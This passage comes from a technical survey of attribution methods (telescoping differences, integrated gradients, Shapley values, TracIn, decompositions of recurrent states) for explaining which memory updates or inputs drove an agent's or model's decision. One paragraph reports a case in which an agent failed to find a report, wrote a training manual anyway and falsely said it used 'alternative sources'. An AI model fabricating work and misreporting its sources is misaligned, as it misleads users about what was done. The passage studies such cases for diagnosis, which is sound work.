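Each eₜ is what the network wrote at word t, reduced by every later forget gate. Because tanh is nonlinear, the effects of the separate parts on f do not simply add up. The surviving-part score for each word is therefore the change in f when its part is added, with the parts added one at a time in word order. These changes also telescope to the same total.

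To illustrate the difference, suppose the state is a single number that starts at zero and halves at every step before the new input is added: sₜ = 0.5sₜ₋₁ + uₜ. Let the inputs be 4, 0 and 2, and let f be the state itself.

| Step | Input | State afterwards | Difference | Surviving part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | | | 3 | 3 |

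Both columns add up to the final state of 3. The differences give step 2 a score of −2, although its input was zero, because the state lost half its value at that step. Step 3 scores only 1 because half of its input replaced what the state lost. Each surviving part is an input minus what later faded from it, so the 4 at the start counts for only 1.

Which column is more informative depends on why the state lost its contents. In this example the loss is automatic, so attributing it to step 2 seems odd. In an LSTM, the forget gate depends partly on the word the network is reading, so a word may matter because it makes the network discard what came before. The surviving-part score shows only that the earlier words faded. Similarly, if an agent saves a warning to a memory bank at nine o'clock and deletes it at noon, a score based on surviving entries assigns zero to both events. The differences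 show the probability moving one way at nine and back at noon, which is what an investigator needs if they suspect that the deletion caused an accident.

If the state never loses anything, the two scores are identical. This is true of the LSTM that Arjona-Medina and colleagues used in their artificial tasks, which had no forget gate, and of a transcript that only grows.

To compare the scores, Murdoch and Szlam used them to build simple classifiers. They searched the training texts for phrases that consistently received high scores for one class, such as "worst customer service ever" for negative reviews, and ranked these phrases. Given a new review, a classifier finds the highest-ranked phrase in the review and returns that phrase's class. The better the scores identify what the LSTM relies on, the closer the classifier should come to the LSTM's accuracy. They tested this method on Yelp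 reviews, on single sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and on WikiMovies, a set of questions to be answered from Wikipedia articles about films. They also tested a gradient score, which measures how sensitive the model is to small changes in the numbers that represent a word.

| Test accuracy (%) | Yelp | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
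| Phrases from surviving-part scores | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Phrases from difference scores | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Phrases from gradient scores | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

The surviving-part scores did better than the difference scores by about five percentage points on Yelp and WikiMovies. On the Stanford sentences, the difference scores did better, but only by about 22 of the 1,821 test sentences. This may be because Yelp reviews are longer. They average 160 words, so the network has many more steps in which to erase earlier information from its state than it has in a single sentence. An agent that works for weeks is closer to the Yelp case.

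This test is indirect because it averages over many texts. A phrase can be a good sign of a negative review in general even if the scores are wrong about its role in a particular one. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) found this weakness when they looked at individual reviews. They collected film reviews in which between one third and two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole, such as one that begins by praising an actress and ends by complaining about her choice of roles. They then measured how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The surviving-part score got 0, because it tended to rate the negative phrases as more positive than the positive ones. Leave-one-out got 0.58, and their new method got 0.74.

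But on single words in Yelp reviews, the surviving-part score agreed better with the weights of a simple word-counting model than the other four methods did. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the older scores mix the sentiment of the whole document into the score of each part. So shares can add up exactly and pick out sensible words on average, but still get the direction of a particular passage wrong.

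### Step-by-step scores for an agent's action

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, apply telescoping to language-model agents. They split an agent's history into components, each of which is one observation or one action. Observations include tool results and retrieved memories, and actions include the agent's written thoughts. They then reveal the components to the model in order and record the log-likelihood of the action the agent eventually took:

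ψᵢ = log P(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

The score of component i is its temporal gain, gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁. A gain of 2.3 means the component made the action about ten times as likely. The gains telescope, so they sum to the log-likelihood with the full history minus the baseline, which is the log-likelihood with only the first component. Qian and colleagues note that other measures could replace the log-likelihood, such as a reward model's score for whether the action is appropriate, but leave those for future work.

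In one of their cases, the agent is a family's financial assistant with instructions to be extremely frugal. The user had earlier ignored its advice to look for something cheaper, bought an expensive gaming laptop, and reported a month later that the laptop had helped them earn $800. When the user then asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommends it. The user's report about the laptop received the highest gain of any component. The agent's next response, in which it recalled the laptop and reconsidered its view of expensive purchases, also scored highly. Nothing in the history is an error, so a tool that detects only failed steps would have missed the change in the agent's values.

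In a case much like the courier's, an agent that oversees deliveries has a memory with fields for the weather, the delivery location and the level of risk. After the user reports a heavy rainstorm, the agent updates its memory and moves the delivery from the front door to the garage. The memory update had the highest gain of any step, and within it the highest gains were for the entries that gave the risk as "HIGH" and the weather as "Heavy Rain". A person asked to explain the decision might have named the user's message, which prompted the update. The update probably had the highest gain because the agent's instructions tie the delivery location to these fields, so the garage became much more likely once the fields held the new values.

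The case also points to a weakness of using the likelihood of the agent's exact words. Suppose an agent writes "I will move the parcel to the garage" just before it does so. That sentence makes the action almost certain, so it may get much of the credit that would otherwise go to whatever led the agent to write it. If most of the gain appears at the last written thought, a developer should treat that thought as a second decision to explain and compute the gains again with it as the target.

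A low score can be informative. In a third case, an agent searched the web for a report, failed to find it, and wrote a training manual anyway, saying that it had used "alternative sources". The user's request, which described the report's main ideas, received the highest gain, rather than the search results. This is good evidence that the agent made up the manual from the request.

Once they have found an influential component, Qian and colleagues score each sentence in it by adding two quantities. The drop is the sentence's leave-one-out score, measured in log-likelihood. The hold is the log-likelihood with only that sentence in the context, minus the log-likelihood with everything up to and including the component. When the two are added, the terms for the full text cancel, leaving

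score = log P(a | the sentence alone) − log P(a | everything else up to that point)

A sentence therefore scores well if it supports the action better by itself than all the rest does without it.

They compared this score with other methods on eight agent histories, seven of which they designed themselves. Five people marked the sentences they thought had contributed most to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had chosen. A method scored a hit if at least one of its top k sentences was among them. The combined score had a hit rate of 0.94 with k = 1 and 1.00 with k = 3. Leave-one-out and ContextCite, which removes many random sets of sentences and fits a simple model to the results, each had a hit rate of 0.81 with k = 1 and 0.94 with k = 3.

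These differences are small in absolute terms. All the rates are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers scored sixteen components, so the lead at k = 1 amounts to two of them. The labels also reflect what people found plausible, which may differ from what influenced the model. More importantly for telescoping, the test begins after the temporal gains have selected the components, so it measures only how well each method ranks the sentences inside them. The only evidence for the gains themselves is the eight case descriptions. Chen and colleagues' comparison on AgentDojo is a much larger test, and it found neither step-by-step scores nor leave-one-out consistently better.

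## Why does the path from one state to another matter?

Telescoping follows the order of the agent's updates. In the refund example, the agent wrote note A (the customer is a long-standing member) before note B (the parcel arrived damaged), so A got a share of 0.05 and B got 0.70. If the customer had mentioned the damage first, the agent would have written B and then A. The probability of a refund would have gone from 0.05 to 0.20 to 0.80, giving B a share of 0.15 and A a share of 0.60. Both orders leave the same two notes in memory and produce the same total change of 0.75, but A now looks more important than B.

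Each order is a path from the empty memory to the full one. To divide the total between the notes, a developer has to pick one of these paths or average over several.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, the best-known path-based method, to explain a neural network's output by its input, such as the pixels of an image. An obvious measure is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly, but it describes the function only near the current input. For example, a function might rise from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and stay flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

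Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting at a baseline, such as a black image, and moving in a straight line to the actual input, adding up the gradients on the way. For a function F, a baseline x′ and an input x, the share of input number i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient with respect to input i along the line, and the factor in front is how far that input moved. In practice, a program estimates the integral from the gradients at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points.

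We can see why the shares add up by dividing the line into many short steps. In each step, the output changes by roughly the sum, over all the inputs, of the gradient times the distance that input moved. The changes over all the steps add up to F(x) − F(x′), and the approximation becomes exact as the steps get shorter. Integrated gradients sums the same amounts by input instead of by step, so the total is the same. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the computed shares come close to this total and using more points if they don't.

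### The same total with different shares

This argument holds for a curved path as well as a straight one. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, derive the method as a line integral and note that the total depends only on the path's endpoints. The individual shares also depend on the gradients along the path.

The refund example shows how. Let a and b run from 0, when a note is absent, to 1, when it is present. The formula

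f(a, b) = 0.05 + 0.05a + 0.15b + 0.55ab

gives the right probability for all four possible memories. The gradient for a is 0.05 + 0.55b, so note A matters more when B is already there. If a rises first, b is still 0 and A gets 0.05. If b rises first, A gets 0.05 + 0.55 = 0.60. On the straight line a and b rise together, so b is 0.5 on average and A gets 0.325. B gets the remaining 0.425.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line partly because it treats inputs symmetrically. If two inputs play interchangeable roles in the function and have the same values, they get the same share, and they argue that no other single path guarantees this. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that single out integrated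 gradients within a class of methods.

Symmetry is a sensible requirement for the pixels of an image, which have no history, but it is less obviously right for an agent's updates because they happened in a particular order. The straight line explains the difference between the first and last states using only those two states, so two agents that start and finish with the same memories get identical shares whatever happened in between.

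Suppose the support agent writes A, writes B, deletes A and then deletes B. The probability of a refund starts at 0.05 and becomes 0.10, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.05 after the four updates. The memory is empty at the start and the end, so a straight line between those two states has no length and every share is zero. Along the actual path, the updates have shares of 0.05, 0.70, −0.60 and −0.15. A manager needs these shares to understand why the agent issued refunds for an hour and then stopped.

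### Averaging over every order

A memory cannot contain half a note. A language model does convert words into vectors, and a program can draw a line between two vectors, but most points on the line correspond to no word. One method in the software library that Enguehard (2023) describes in *Time Interpret* therefore hops from one real word to another. For whole notes, the usual solution is to add them one at a time and average over every possible order. The result is the Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of people earn together. The Shapley value of note i is

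φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of [f(notes before i, plus i) − f(notes before i)]

With two notes there are only two orders:

| Order | Note A | Note B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| B first | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.425 | 0.75 |

The averages match the straight-line shares because the formula for f(a, b) can also describe a memory that contains the first note with probability a and the second with probability b. For inputs that really are continuous, the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line, the first number is the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley value gives each number half, because whichever one moves second raises the output from 0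 to 1. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

Averaging helps when two notes contain the same information. If each note records the damage and either one alone raises the probability of a refund to 0.80, averaging gives each note 0.375, while telescoping gives all the credit to the first and leave-one-out gives none to either. *MeClear* (2026), a paper on removing harmful memories from agents, proves the general case. When either of two entries is enough to cause the same harm, each gets half the blame because it comes first in half of the orders. These scores would lead a manager to check both notes, but they don't show when the agent's behaviour changed.

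The main practical drawback is the amount of computation. Telescoping over twelve updates requires measuring 13 states. Exact Shapley values require measuring every combination of the twelve, which means 4,096 memories, or more than 400,000 runs at 100 replays each. Developers can reduce the computation by sampling orders or by using a measure that is faster to compute. *MemLens* (2026) defines a Shapley value for an agent's stored memories, where f measures how well a proxy model answers a question when given a set of those memories.

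A developer also cannot get the missing measurements from logs. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) examines which values can be determined from the combinations of memories that occurred in a deployed agent, since those are the only ones available. An agent that wrote A and then B was never in a state with B alone. If the probability of a refund in that state were 0.60 instead of 0.20, the agent's history would look the same, but A's Shapley value would be 0.125 instead of 0.325. A developer would have to replay the agent with B alone to distinguish the two cases.

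### Orders that never happened

Some combinations are hard even to define. Suppose the agent has no refund rule in memory and approves a $300 refund with probability 0.60. It then saves the instruction "Ask a manager before refunding more than $100", which lowers the probability to 0.10. Later it changes $100 to $500 in that instruction, and the probability returns to 0.60. Telescoping assigns −0.50 to the first update and +0.50 to the edit.

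Computing the Shapley value also requires the order in which the edit comes before the creation step, when there is nothing to edit. The developer must decide what the edit does in that case. If it does nothing, this order ends with the $100 limit in force, and its shares add up to −0.50, although the actual total is zero. If it writes the finished $500 instruction and the later creation step changes nothing, both shares in this order are zero. The averages are then −0.25 and +0.25, half the size of the actual changes, because half the weight goes to an order in which the $100 limit never existed.

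*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) avoids this by averaging only over orders consistent with known causes. An entry must come before its edit, while an unrelated note can go anywhere, so three of the six orders of these three updates remain. If every update depends on the previous one, only the actual order remains, and the average is the same as telescoping. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) shows that restricting the orders can also make the calculation easier, taking only polynomial time in some settings where exact ordinary Shapley values are intractable.

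However, the shares now depend on the developer's list of what caused what. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes that asymmetric values can change when someone adds a causal link of zero strength. In the refund example, declaring that note B depended on note A removes the order in which B comes first, and A's share falls from 0.325 to 0.05, even though the agent's response to each possible memory has not changed. The paper suggests using asymmetric values when there is a clear temporal order, and symmetric ones when the causal model may be wrong.

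Timestamps show the order in which an agent changed its state, but not whether one change depended on another. An edit command does show dependence, because it specifies text that must already exist. It is harder to tell whether one note depended on an earlier note without a replay.

It is therefore fair to compare against an order that never happened if chance decided which update came first, as when a customer could have mentioned either fact at the start, but not if the second update could not have existed without the first. Even a possible combination of updates may be unusual enough to make the comparison misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that Shapley values could have this problem when they mix parts of the baseline and the input into a combination unlike any the network saw in training.

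### Explaining a rise in a patient's risk

*Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) compares path-based and telescoping scores on a practical problem. A doctor sees a hospital patient during morning rounds, and some hours later a warning system reports that the patient's risk of dying has increased. Dozens or hundreds of new measurements may have arrived by then, and the doctor needs to know which ones matter. The paper's models are recurrent networks, which update a hidden state with each measurement, so the doctor's question resembles that of a dispatcher looking at a list of memory updates.

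Their path-based method, temporal integrated gradients, uses a baseline in which nothing has changed since the doctor's visit. The baseline keeps the time and type of every measurement but replaces each value after the visit with the last one before it. Suppose a patient's temperature was 99°F at noon, 100.1 at one o'clock, 100.2 at two and 100.9 at three, and the doctor visited at half past one. The baseline sequence is 99, 100.1, 100.1, 100.1. The method then integrates along a straight line from this sequence to the actual one. If a patient's temperature has risen from 98 to 102, a slight change around 102 may hardly affect the prediction, but the line also passes through the fever threshold at 100.4, where the model may be much more sensitive.

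These shares add up to the current risk minus the risk the model would predict if the same tests had all come back unchanged. This total can differ from the rise in risk since the visit because the model's prediction also depends on which tests the staff order. Hardt and colleagues explain that clinicians often order a test because they are worried, so the pattern of testing can be as informative as the results.

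The telescoping method gives the network one measurement at a time and scores each by the change in predicted risk, pₜ − pₜ₋₁, which Hardt and colleagues call a discrete time derivative. The scores add up to the total rise in risk, and later measurements never alter the scores of earlier ones. The scores are noisy, so the researchers trained a network with a penalty on changes between consecutive predictions, which gives a smoother series.

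The study used records of more than 50,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, and looked for alerts between 12 and 24 hours after admission. An alert meant the predicted risk of death had risen by at least half and was now at least 0.2. One intensive-care doctor and two medical students jointly rated 40 alerts, covering more than 800 laboratory results and vital signs. For each alert, every method chose three new results from different tests. A choice counted as correct if the raters thought it very or extremely likely to show that the patient had got worse.

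The comparison also included attention weights, which indicate how much a network uses each earlier step, and two simple statistics. The odds ratio measures how strongly a value in a certain range is associated with death, and the Rothman index compares the risk at that value with the risk at an average value. The kidney column comes from a second test on 100 cases of acute kidney injury. An answer was correct if the highest-scored result was a recent urine or creatinine measurement, because those measurements define the condition.

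| Method | Mortality alerts: precision of top three (95% interval) | Kidney injury: precision of top one |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 (0.16–0.33) | 0.10 |
| Plain gradients | 0.31 (0.23–0.39) | 0.52 |
| Attention weights | 0.33 (0.23–0.43) | 0.30 |
| Smoothed time derivatives | 0.40 (0.30–0.50) | 0.47 |
| Odds ratio, minus its earlier value | 0.52 (0.39–0.63) | 0.40 |
| Rothman index, minus its earlier value | 0.52 (0.42–0.63) | 0.44 |
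| Odds ratio, new results only | 0.52 (0.42–0.62) | 0.53 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 (0.47–0.68) | 0.55 |

Temporal integrated gradients came first in both evaluations. Its lead over the smoothed derivatives on mortality alerts is fairly large, although their intervals overlap slightly, and the derivatives' interval also overlaps that of random choice. This lead is likely because a derivative attributes to a test result the effect of everything that happened at that step, including the fact that the test was taken at all. The path-based method cancels out the effect of taking the test by keeping the same pattern of tests in the baseline.

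The odds ratio, which ignores the network, scored 0.52, so much of what the raters rewarded was the choice of medically alarming values. They judged whether a result was a sign of deterioration, not whether the network relied on it.

One case of suspected sepsis shows what the carried-forward baseline adds. The predicted risk rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. The odds ratio, even after subtracting earlier values, selected a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. The temperature had already been 100.8°F, urine output had already been low, and the oxygen level had already been 100%. The raters accepted only the temperature and urine output. The oxygen level probably scored well because high levels are common in patients on ventilators. Temporal integrated gradients selected a diastolic blood pressure of 55, a mean blood pressure of 74 and the low urine output, and the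 raters accepted all three. The two blood pressures were only somewhat low, but they had fallen from 72 and 95, where they had been steady for hours.

Hardt and colleagues used one model to produce the alerts and others to produce the explanations, so that poor alerts would not affect the comparison of explanations. They acknowledge that the explanations may therefore not be faithful to the alerts. The same problem would arise if a developer used one language model to score the memory updates behind another model's decision. The smoothed derivatives also came from a network with its own training penalty, so the table compares models as well as methods.

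### Paths through earlier observations

Later work has tried to replace the straight line with a more realistic path. When the baseline is zero, the line shrinks every reading in a time series together, and Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that the intermediate sequences may be unlike any the model was trained on. Even so, plain integrated gradients did better than three more recent methods in their test on MIMIC-III. They removed the 50 highest-scored points one at a time and added up how much the prediction changed. The total was 0.342 for integrated gradients, 0.204 for the best of the three, and 0.366 for their own method, which keeps random segments of the real series in place.

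*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) applies this kind of test to changes in a prediction. The model's input is only a fixed window of recent observations. With a suitable attribution method and a fixed baseline, the change between two predictions splits exactly into three parts: the effect of observations that entered the window, the changed effect of observations that stayed, and the loss of observations that dropped out. An agent with a limited context has the same three sources of change. For example, an old instruction can start to matter because of a new message, or stop mattering because it no longer fits in the context.

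Their method, SWING, draws its path through windows the model actually received as input. It starts from the window just before each prediction, moves in short straight segments from one past window to the next, and averages over several such paths so that the shares add up to the change. On a task of predicting patients' deterioration, removing the 50 readings that SWING scored highest changed the result by 23.87 thousandths, compared with 19.64 for the best competing method and 13.42 for integrated gradients. Removing the 50 it scored lowest changed the result by only 17.76 thousandths, compared with 29.22 for the next best method.

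It is less clear how much of this comes from the path. For predictions 24 steps apart, Kim and colleagues also tested a version of SWING without either the past-window baseline or the path through history. This version did better than the full SWING at finding the readings that mattered most (45.82 against 41.07) but much worse at identifying those that didn't matter (104.05 against 60.29, where lower is better). Because it lacks both features, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the path.

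A direct test of SWING by another group was less favourable. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, used it to explain alerts from simulated data-centre sensors. They mainly wanted to save computing time by calculating a new explanation only when it was worthwhile, and their system recalculated only about 8% of the time on the temperature data. They also compared five methods on 50 temperature readings by masking the highest-scored inputs and measuring how much this reduced the change in the prediction. The average reduction was 0.0261 for KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and 0.0236 for integrated gradients with a zero baseline. For SWING it was −0.0154, meaning that masking its highest-scored inputs made the change slightly larger.

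The two groups removed inputs in different ways, which may account for part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues replaced each removed reading with the most recent earlier value, which resembles the comparison built into SWING. Rajkumar and colleagues replaced it with zero on the normalised scale, as ordinary integrated gradients roughly does. Rajkumar and colleagues also used only one simulated data stream and one trained model, and they had not checked their version of SWING against the original code. The shares from their version still added up to the change in the prediction, within a small numerical error, but as with telescoping, this is not evidence that the individual shares are right.

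### When the state is a model's weights

During training, a model's persistent state is its weights, and each training step is an update. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, apply telescoping to this case. Their method, TracIn, tracks the loss on one test example, a number that is lower when the model's prediction is better. If training uses one example at a time, the influence of training example z on test example z′ is

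influence(z, z′) = the sum, over the steps that used z, of [loss on z′ before the step − loss on z′ after it]

Adding up the influence of every training example gives the total fall in the loss on the test example z′. But this exact version requires choosing z′ before training begins. The practical version estimates each change in the loss from the gradients for z′ and the training example z at a few saved checkpoints. The estimate is positive when a step that lowers the loss on z would also lower it on z′.

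To test it, the researchers mislabelled 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. A mislabelled image tends to have a large influence on its own loss, because few other images help the model learn its label. When they ranked the images by this self-influence, the first 20% of the list contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Two earlier methods found less than half of the wrong labels. One of them, influence functions, approximates leave-one-out for training data, and Garima and colleagues note that it has the same trouble with near-copies as leave-one-out.

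An early checkpoint revealed more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one more of the mislabelled trucks, probably because the model learned different classes at different times. But the checkpoint version ignores the exact order in which training used the examples. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement in one respect, since another run would use a different order. The same reasoning supports averaging over possible orders when the actual order was decided by chance.

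Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divide the change in loss among the weights. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies each weight's movement in a training step by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. They use the same calculation as integrated gradients, but apply it along the path that training took. They note that any path between the weights at the start and end of training would give the same total, and they chose the actual one to study the training process.

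The weights moved back and forth a lot during training, which a straight line from their first values to their last would not show. In a typical step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that had any effect moved in a direction that reduced the loss, depending on the network. In one image classifier, a weight reversed direction about once every seven steps on average.

In the same classifier, the first and last layers increased the loss over the whole of training, while every other layer reduced it. Lan and colleagues then tested whether freezing these layers at their starting values would improve training. Freezing the last layer helped, but freezing the first did not, because the other layers, especially its neighbours, then contributed less. The first layer's share of the change in loss correctly described its part in the original run, but the researchers needed a second run to find out what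 would happen without its updates.

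## Do model caches and hidden states keep changes or only their result?

A language model's internal memory of the text changes with every token. Explaining a decision by those changes requires some record of them. A transformer's key-value cache and a recurrent network's fixed-size hidden state differ in whether they keep one.

Many current models have both an attention cache and recurrent hidden states. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies five of these hybrids. In one of them, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 36 of the 48 layers are recurrent. Their hidden states take up 113 megabytes however long the text becomes, about as much as the model's attention cache for 4,500 tokens.

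### The cache as a log

In an attention layer, each token gets a key and a value, two lists of numbers that are stored in the cache. To produce the next token, the layer computes another list, the query, and compares it with every stored key. It then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys closely match the query. The model processes tokens from left to right, so a later token adds an entry but cannot alter earlier ones. If "dry" appears in an agent's context and "heavy rain" appears further on, the cache holds entries for both.

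*State over Tokens* (2025) notes that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. A developer who has kept the text can therefore rebuild the cache as it was at any earlier point.

Unlike the lines of an ordinary log, cache entries depend on each other. Above the first layer, each entry also contains information from earlier tokens. If a developer deletes the entries for "dry", traces of the word can remain in later entries, which the model computed with the word still in context. Deleting the word from the text and recomputing the cache removes those traces too. Leave-one-out can therefore give the same word two different scores depending on the deletion method, as it can for an entry in a memory bank.

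### The hidden state as a sum of updates

Many recurrent layers store keys and values together in one matrix, S, which they update by a rule of the form

Sₜ = ΦₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here kₜ and vₜ are the key and value for token t, and the matrix kₜvₜᵀ stores the value under the key. The number βₜ sets how strongly the layer writes, and the matrix Φₜ determines how much of the old state remains. To read from the state Sₜ with a query q, the layer computes Sₜᵀq.

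Starting from an empty state, three tokens give

S₁ = β₁k₁v₁ᵀ

S₂ = Φ₂β₁k₁v₁ᵀ + β₂k₂v₂ᵀ

S₃ = Φ₃Φ₂β₁k₁v₁ᵀ + Φ₃β₂k₂v₂ᵀ + β₃k₃v₃ᵀ

The same pattern continues for any number of tokens, so

Sₙ = the sum, over all t, of Φₙ … Φₜ₊₁βₜkₜvₜᵀ

This sum is exact. Each term is what the layer wrote at one token, reduced by the tokens that came after, like the surviving parts that Murdoch and Szlam computed for an LSTM. Reading from the state is also linear, so the result of a query splits into the same terms. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) rewrites Mamba, a widely used family of recurrent models, in a similar way to treat it as a form of attention over earlier tokens. A token's weight then depends on how well its key matches the query and on how much of its update remains in the state.

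Most updates fade quickly. If Φ only multiplies the state by 0.9 at every step, an update keeps 35% of its strength after ten tokens and almost none after a hundred. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each recurrent layer has 48 separate matrices, called heads. Ma and colleagues estimated that in the median head, roughly a third of an update remains after about 17 tokens. Fading to that level took ten tokens or less in 41% of heads and more than 100 in 28%, so only a minority of heads can retain much of an early instruction until a late decision.

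The final matrix is a sum of updates, but it does not show which updates produced it, because many different sequences add up to the same matrix. To compute the separate terms, a developer has to run the text through the model again and save the keys, values, write strengths and decays at each step.

### Two writes to the same key

If a layer only adds new values, repeated writes to similar keys pile up. Zou, Ren and Liu (2026), in *Kaczmarz Linear Attention*, explain how the delta rule avoids this. The layer first reads the value that the state already holds under the new key, then writes only the difference between the new value and the old one. *STEPQuant* (2026) gives the rule for Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layers in several of the hybrids that Ma and colleagues studied. When the decay is a single number gₜ, the rule has the same form as before, with

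Φₜ = gₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged.

Suppose the courier's model stores the weather under a key k of length 1. It writes v₁ for "dry" and later v₂ for "heavy rain", both at full strength (β = 1) and with no decay (g = 1). The state after the first write is kv₁ᵀ. After the second it is

S₂ = (I − kkᵀ)kv₁ᵀ + kv₂ᵀ = kv₂ᵀ

The first term vanishes because kᵀk = 1, so (I − kkᵀ)k = k − k = 0.

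| Memory | Contents after both writes | Result of reading with k |
|---|---|---|
| Attention cache | (k, v₁) and (k, v₂) | ½v₁ + ½v₂ |
| State that only adds | k(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ | v₁ + v₂ |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | kv₂ᵀ | v₂ |
| Delta rule, β = 0.5 | k(0.25v₁ + 0.5v₂)ᵀ | 0.25v₁ + 0.5v₂ |

With β = 1, nothing in the matrix shows that the weather was ever dry, whereas the cache still holds both values. If their keys were identical, attention would average the values, but in practice a transformer can also use each token's position to favour the later entry.

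The unrolled sum gives the "dry" update a share of zero, which is correct for the final state but leaves out part of what the second token did. If that token had written an empty value (v₂ = 0), it would have erased "dry" and left an empty matrix, and both updates would have shares of zero. The difference between successive states, S₂ − S₁ = −kv₁ᵀ, would still record the erasure, as in the earlier case of the deleted warning.

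Keys seldom match exactly. If the two keys have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, reading with the first key after both writes gives 0.36v₁ + 0.8v₂. Writing about something similar can therefore erase most of a stored fact.

### Where the exact split ends

The unrolled sum treats the keys, write strengths and decays as fixed, although the model computes all of them from the text. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which explains the predictions of image models, notes that credit passes through the recurrence easily once these are held fixed. *MambaLRP* (2024) is one method that does this. A token then gets no credit for making the layer keep or discard what came before, as with the surviving-part scores for an LSTM.

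The layers around the memory cause another problem. Before writing to the state, Mamba mixes each token with a few of its neighbours and applies a curved function, SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If two neighbours each contribute 1, the output is SiLU(2) = 1.76. Computing their outputs separately gives 0.73 each, or 1.46 in total, so the remaining 0.30 comes from both tokens jointly.

In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) measured this error in a 48-layer Mamba-2 model by splitting each layer's output among the tokens. The average error per layer rose from 0.21 in the first third of the network to 0.57 in the last third. When they retrained the model without the SiLU step, the error fell to zero and translation quality barely changed (83.3, compared with 83.4 for the original). Even in that version, the split treats the gates as fixed.

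An approximate split can still be useful. Pitorro and Treviso trained a small Mamba-2 model to repeat a string of 50 tokens, a task where it is clear which earlier token each output should depend on. Their scores identified these tokens with an average precision of 0.86, compared with 0.49 for the method from *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*.

The size of a contribution can also be a poor guide to its importance. Ma and colleagues found that in the median head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a single component makes up 75% of the state's energy (the sum of its squared entries), and its direction hardly depends on the prompt. Even random tokens produce much the same direction. Removing the component raised the model's loss by 0.073 nats per token, but replacing it with its average over other prompts raised the loss by only 0.002. The model therefore depends on this component, even though it contains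 little information about the particular text. Scores based on size alone would mostly credit a component that is nearly the same for every prompt.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does give tokens credit for their effects on gates. It calculates the log-probability of a fixed response with the original prompt and again with the chosen tokens masked, then traces the difference back through the network. In place of the gradient that ordinary methods use, it divides the actual change in an operation's output by the actual change in its input. When both factors of a product change, it averages each factor's contribution over the two orders in which they could change. For example, if a gate rises from 0.5 to 1 while the content it multiplies rises from 2 to 6, the product rises by 5, from 1 to 6. The gate gets credit for 2 of that increase and the content for 3.

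These shares add up exactly to the change in log-probability. On Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model, Liang and colleagues masked the highest-scored tokens first and measured how quickly the response became less likely. Its probability fell faster than with an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks. They also tested both methods on 48 questions that required combining facts, letting each select its highest-ranked sentences, up to 30% of the passage. Their method's selection included every supporting fact for 96% of the questions, compared with 58% for FlashTrace.

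*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) applies similar rules to a recurrent image classifier. Its shares add up almost exactly to the difference in output, but the effects of intervening on separate parts of the network do not add up in the same way. Kakati and Puhan conclude that the shares do not predict what an intervention would do. They also put four errors into their program to test their checks, and the shares still added up with one of them. Their method did better than MambaLRP when they replaced the highest-scored pixels with the average colour, but this advantage largely disappeared when they blurred the pixels instead.

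### When a cache loses entries

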